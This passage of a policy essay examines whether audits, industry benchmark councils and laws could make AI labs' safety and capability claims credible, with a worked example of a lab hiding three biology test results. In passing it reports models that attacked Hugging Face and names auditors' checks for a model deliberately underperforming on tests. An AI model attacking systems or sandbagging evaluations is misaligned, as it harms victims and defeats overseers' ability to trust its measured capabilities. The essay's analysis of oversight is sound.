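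Signing a statement is much easier than slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company won't limit the pace of its development alone, though it will admit embedded evaluators. That position fits the statement, which calls for industry-wide tools. In September, OpenAI likewise called for common measurements and incident reporting "for better collective action" in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*.

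### Competition without distrust

Competition could explain most of this even if every lab believed every report. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that helps improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without such AI. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company in that position has a strong reason to keep going even when it knows exactly what its rivals are doing. Accurate reports might lead it to move faster if they showed that a competitor was close behind.

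If distrust is the main obstacle to restraint, reliable information about rivals should make labs more willing to restrain themselves. Such information would change little if competition is the main obstacle, unless labs could also punish cheating. The reasons labs have given for loosening their promises point towards competition, but Anthropic's insistence on verification suggests that distrust would still be a problem for any agreement to slow down.

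A lab will sometimes slow down without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The reasons it gave were its models' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. It also estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI didn't make any of these measures conditional on what a rival did.

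The pause doesn't prove that OpenAI would give up its position for safety, because it was short and models that might break into OpenAI's own systems threatened the company directly. Some work on Astra also continued under the strictest security controls, although the 2025 policy requires OpenAI to halt a Critical model's development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Continuing was consistent with the policy if the new controls met that standard, but outsiders had only OpenAI's word that they did. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on September 1 and released the model two days later. The episode still shows that a lab's own test results can lead it to give up time in a race.

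No published study appears to measure trust between AI labs. The evidence consists of policy documents, executives' remarks and a few joint projects, and none of it shows what the staff of one lab believe about another's reports. Researchers could ask safety staff at each company how likely they think it is that an outside check would confirm a rival's specific claims, then repeat the survey after a public dispute. If an outside body then checked the claims, researchers could also tell whether the dispute had made the staff's estimates more accurate or merely lower.

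## Would audits and legal duties settle the disputes?

METR negotiated its access to the labs one project at a time. Brundage and colleagues want to replace these one-off deals with standard audits of each company's safety and security claims. Lawmakers have made some false statements illegal. An audit can uncover a misleading claim, and the company may then face penalties if the claim broke the law.

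### What auditors would check

The auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. For each, they would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use and how managers decide on a release. A coding score on a launch page would mostly fall outside the audit.

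Audits differ in depth, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Rough cost | Ready by (January 2026 forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, its written reasoning and a few private documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, past incidents, release decisions and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
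| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of every model, internal messages about safety, and any system or decision the auditor asks about | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware samples and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the last two dates were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. The proposal recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 resembled AAL-2 in its length and its use of interviews and internal data, but METR had no access to unreleased models.

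### One claim at four levels

Suppose a lab announces that its model is below the biology threshold. It ran 40 biology tests but reported only the 37 in which the model did badly. In the other three, a specialist's prompts got much better answers from the model. A rival lab wants to know whether to believe the announcement.

After an AAL-1 audit, the rival can believe that competent outsiders looked for the ability with standard methods and didn't find it. The auditor runs its own tests with the safety filters off, so it may notice if the lab's tests were badly built. But it takes the lab's word for most other things, so the lab could pass without mentioning the three tests. Brundage and colleagues concede that an audit at this level can miss abilities that take sophisticated prompting and can't detect intentional concealment.

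At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the lab's own tests, looks for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, and confirms that customers get the model it examined. The proposal lists cherry-picked results among the faults this level can detect. If the auditor picks ten of the 40 tests at random from the lab's log and compares them with the public report, the chance of finding at least one omission is

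1 − (30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38) = 59%

With 20 tests, the chance rises to 88%. An auditor who compared the whole log with the report would find all three, but only if the lab had logged them. The rival can now believe that the reported tests happened as described and that the lab wasn't careless, but it can't rule out that the lab deliberately hid something.

An AAL-3 auditor can question anyone relevant and read internal messages about safety, so to hide the three tests, the specialist and their colleagues would have to avoid mentioning them at all. The rival can reasonably treat the claim as very likely true, and can expect to hear if it stops being true. However, the checks on computing use at this level aim to catch large undisclosed training runs, and could miss a biology test, which uses a tiny fraction of that computing power.

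Only AAL-4 is meant to catch small hidden jobs and selective disclosure by a company that is trying to deceive its auditors. Several independently chosen teams inspect the company, and whistleblowers can earn rewards. Even a rival that expects the company to cheat can believe it has seen all the evidence. The rival may still disagree about what the evidence means, because a written biology test may poorly predict whether a novice could make a weapon in a real laboratory.

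These differences matter for restraint between labs. In the assurance game described earlier, a favourable report could change a lab's decision only if fewer than about 71% of cheaters could obtain one. An AAL-1 audit would catch honest mistakes, but most deliberate cheaters could probably pass it, so it would do little to reassure a suspicious rival.

### Checking a score, a selection or a conclusion

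An auditor can confirm that a number is right without asking why the lab published that number, or whether it supports the lab's conclusion. These are separate jobs, and they need different evidence:

| What the auditor checks | Evidence needed | An earlier dispute where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| A score | The test, the settings and the exact model | Llama 4, where outsiders couldn't match Meta's results |
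| The selection of scores | Every run, including discarded ones, and comparable scores for rivals | Grok 3, where xAI left out o3-mini's voted score |
| A safety conclusion | The threshold, the full argument and any evidence against it | Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" |

An audit of the Grok 3 score alone would have confirmed the 93.3% without addressing the complaint. A reporting standard such as STREAM makes a score easier to check, but an auditor needs the lab's private records to check what the lab chose to report.

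Desai (2026), criticizing the White House accord on AI in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake findings about a narrow set of safeguards for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, so stricter rules for auditors could bring it business, but the warning is sound. A lab could advertise that an auditor had "verified" its biology results when the auditor had only rerun the tests the lab chose.

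### How the database industry handled the same quarrel

In the mid-1980s, computer and database companies competed over whose system could process the most transactions, such as withdrawals from cash machines. Many quoted results on TP1, a benchmark that inflated scores by leaving out the network and the pauses of human users. Nobody supervised the tests. In *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, Shanley (1998) recalls companies' frustration that their competitors' claims "were ruining every vendor's credibility", which is the erosion view applied to another industry.

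In 1985, the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others published a better test, DebitCredit, which included the network and the users and covered the system's full cost as well as its speed. But companies often dropped the requirements that lowered their scores while keeping the benchmark's name, and one analyst wrote that the situation got worse.

In August 1988, eight companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). Over the next five years it added one rule after another:

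| Date | New rule | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | A full disclosure report with every result | Outsiders couldn't see how a company had run the test |
| 1990–1991 | A board to investigate challenges, followed by a vote of the members, who could strike out a result | Rivals read the reports and objected, but had nowhere to take their objections |
| 1991 | Fair-use rules requiring accuracy, candour and care in publicity | Advertisements claimed more than the results showed |
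| 1993 | A ban on "benchmark specials", and certified auditors to approve each result before publication | The Oracle dispute |

In April 1993, the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option to its database software solely to inflate its TPC score. Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules, which didn't forbid such options. Shanley, who worked for the council, thinks this reply was partly justified.

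The TPC never formally ruled on the accusation. Instead, it banned features whose main purpose was to raise a benchmark score with no matching real-world use. The ban took effect in June 1994, and Oracle withdrew all its affected results by October, 18 months after the accusation. François Chollet's rule against harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 follows the same principle. A similar ban would also have kept Meta's leaderboard version of Llama 4 off Chatbot Arena.

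The company being tested keeps a good deal of control even under the audit system. According to slides from the software conference FOSDEM, the company commissions the audit, runs the test and writes the disclosure report. The auditor validates the results and may rerun the test or add checks.

Shanley calls this system "very effective" at stopping most bad results before publication, though that is the council's own verdict. The system didn't end the quarrels over publicity. TPC's *Press Releases* include a 2009 reprimand of Oracle for breaking the fair-use rules. In November 2021, the data company Databricks announced an official record, its competitor Snowflake responded with a post about "competing with integrity", and Databricks published a rebuttal.

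### Would it work for AI?

The TPC gave rivals a detailed report to examine and a body that could strike out the result, and AI labs have neither. An AI council could demand the harness, effort setting, number of attempts and cost for every model in a launch table. Under such a rule, xAI would have had to give Grok 3 and o3-mini the same number of tries or disclose that it hadn't. The TPC's history also gives some support to the discipline view, since complaints from rivals led the council to create the challenge procedure, though they were of little use before then.

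Full disclosure is harder for AI labs than for database companies, because labs have good reason to keep many test questions private. An auditor would have to examine privately much of what database companies could read for themselves, so competitors couldn't catch a lenient auditor by reading the same report.

The precedent is also little help with missing results. TPC auditors review results that companies want to publish, so a company can withhold a disappointing one. The system checks scores and, to some extent, how companies use them in publicity, but it doesn't require companies to reveal everything they ran.

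Database companies all wanted high scores, so an auditor who confirmed that a system had processed 3,692 transactions a second didn't need to ask whether it could have gone faster. But a lab may prefer a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation, so one of the most important questions is whether the model could have scored higher if the lab had tried harder.

TPC scores didn't directly measure useful performance, even with careful rules. The top score on the council's first benchmark rose about 111-fold, from 33 transactions a second to 3,692. Shanley says this greatly overstated the real improvement, partly because the early tests were poorly tuned and partly because companies learned how to get higher scores. An audited AI score could likewise be accurate and still exaggerate how much customers would gain.

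The council was also slow by AI standards. GPT-6 Astra appeared two months after the official score that started the argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. If an AI council took 18 months to deal with a complaint, hardly anyone would still be using the model by the time it ruled.

### What the rules require in December 2026

The current rules deal mainly with safety, and most of them don't require an audit:

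| Rule | Status | Claims covered | Who checks | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 29, 2026 | None directly, only the controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour | An auditor the company hires, and a committee of its board | None announced |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Statements about catastrophic risk and the company's safety framework | The state attorney general, with no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
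| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Required safety documents and incident reports | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Commission enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Evidence about severe, large-scale risks | The EU's AI Office, and outside evaluators in some cases | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
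| US consumer-protection law | In force | Claims likely to mislead customers | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it |
| US securities law | In force | Claims that matter to investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors through the courts | Penalties and damages |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to test them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The outside auditor would assess whether the controls work, but nothing in the accord requires anyone to check the results table a company publishes when it launches a model.

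The accord's first deadline is December 31, 2026. The companies have agreed to form their teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold their first board reviews by then too. No date has been set for the auditors to finish. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

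Desai mainly objects that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could commission an AAL-2 audit and another a short review of its paperwork, and both would have kept the promise. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, so they could still fill this gap. The TPC also began as a voluntary agreement among eight competitors.

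SB 53 has more force. A company has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must also use the report to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. If the law had been in effect in July 2025, it would have turned the complaint about Grok 4's missing safety report into a legal question.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The word "misleading" could cover a lab that reported 37 true results and hid three alarming ones. As worded, the ban could also cover a lab that exaggerated a danger. But the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, and a prosecutor would still need to find out about the three hidden results.

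Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers, which must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither state's law is likely to settle an argument about which model is better at coding.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a report on each model that poses a severe, large-scale risk. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that the code requires independent assessment in some situations. A company is exempt, for example, if it can show that its model is about as safe as one already assessed. Meta refused to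 sign the code in 2025, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

The AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, so it could ask for the missing biology tests. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Most of the evidence goes to the regulator, not the public, so a rival might learn only that the Commission had taken no action.

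For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be €600 million. If a lab thought it had a 10% chance of getting caught, that fine would have an expected cost of €60 million. A $1 million fine would have an expected cost of $100,000, less than the price of an AAL-1 audit. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a finding that a lab had lied about a biological danger could hurt it far more than the fine. Even so, a small fine needs a good chance of detection to deter labs.

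### Customers and investors

The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. Half-truths count as deceptive, so the rule can apply to selective evidence as well as false numbers. Vague boasts such as "a new standard for professional work" generally aren't treated as deceptive.

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies received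 similar demands. A subpoena doesn't mean that either company broke the law, but the FTC can use it to obtain internal records that no rival or journalist could.

Securities law is better suited to dealing with a misleading conclusion. A company that sells shares to the public is liable if its registration statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out facts investors need to avoid being misled. Investors don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the company omits important facts about the basis for that opinion.

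A company might write in such a document, "We believe AI has not doubled our pace of research", when its best private estimate is 1.97 times. The belief may be sincere, but a court could ask whether investors would have wanted to know how close the estimate was. But securities law protects investors, and a fact can be vital to public safety without affecting a share price. Enforcement is also slow and usually comes after investors have lost money.

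### If the lab pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a lab's fees has a reason to be lenient. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They also worry about assessors who own shares in a lab or hope to work there later.

The proposed remedy is a pooled fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, which would be roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected channel for reporting interference. Even $10 million would pay for about ten AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, so the cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle for companies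 of this size.

Pooling audit fees breaks the link between a lab's payment and its auditor's verdict. It doesn't give the auditor a right of access to the lab, and the labs could still jointly withhold money if contributions were voluntary. Rotating auditors has a drawback too, because a new team needs time to understand a company, and AAL-3 depends on engagements that last for years. Brundage and colleagues would require outside payment only from AAL-3 upwards. For all audits, they want disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and a body that audits the auditors and can remove their accreditation.

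The TPC's experience suggests that an audit can be reliable even when the audited company pays for it. Its auditors had good reason to be careful because competitors would read the disclosure report and could challenge the result. AI auditors who work with secret evidence wouldn't face that check, which makes the "auditor of auditors" more important.

### Too few experts, and too little time

Qualified auditors may be harder to find than the money to pay them. Suppose six companies each release four major models a year, and each release needs a team of five for three months. That would take 30 full-time specialists, and the labs could offer most of them better-paid jobs. The accord's deadline makes the shortage worse because six companies have to hire auditors in the same few weeks. Desai thinks audit teams should combine technical evaluators with people experienced in checking controls and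 evidence, which would widen the pool. A financial auditor can check whether a company followed its release procedure without being able to judge its virology questions.

A slow audit may also be out of date when it appears. A three-month audit that began when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra would have ended after GPT-6.2 came out in mid-November. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings be withdrawn automatically when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, with automated monitoring of the models. Desai describes a new certification for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting. Testing every quarter could still miss a model's first few weeks on the market.

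### Leaks, and bad news that nobody looks for

An auditor with access to model weights and research plans is a target for thieves, and a lab may fear that a careless auditor will reveal its methods to a competitor. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and security testers under strict contracts. Auditors can also work on a lab's premises, and only some of them need to see the most sensitive files. RUSI's *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026) matches kinds of access to the risks they create and suggests ways to reduce those risks. This is a better response to labs' concerns than refusing access, because checking how a lab selected its test results usually doesn't require a copy of the model.

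A rival would still have to trust the auditor's judgement, as with METR's redacted findings about Anthropic. It would help if the auditor clearly stated the assurance level and anything it couldn't examine.

Audits and laws could also make labs less willing to look for bad news. A lab that must disclose every alarming result can run fewer tests so that it has fewer such results to disclose. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that a new test will reveal a danger, and that disclosing it would cause a delay costing $50 million. The test's expected cost is then $5 million. If the lab values the safety knowledge at $3 million, it will skip the test, though the public might value the knowledge far more. A written warning can also become evidence in a lawsuit.

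The best reply is to reduce what a lab gains by not testing. If an auditor will run the biology test anyway, the lab gains nothing by avoiding it and is better off finding the problem first. A rule could set a minimum list of tests and treat a missing result as a failure to show that the model is safe. Brundage and colleagues also expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before publication, which makes an unwelcome finding less damaging.

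But a fixed list of required tests covers only the dangers people had thought of when they wrote it. The most valuable test may be one that an employee invents later, which no auditor would have known to demand. A law that punishes concealment but protects honest discovery would give that employee's manager less reason to block the test. SB 53's good-faith exception partly does this by protecting reasonable statements that later turn out to be wrong, but it doesn't reward a lab for looking for new dangers.
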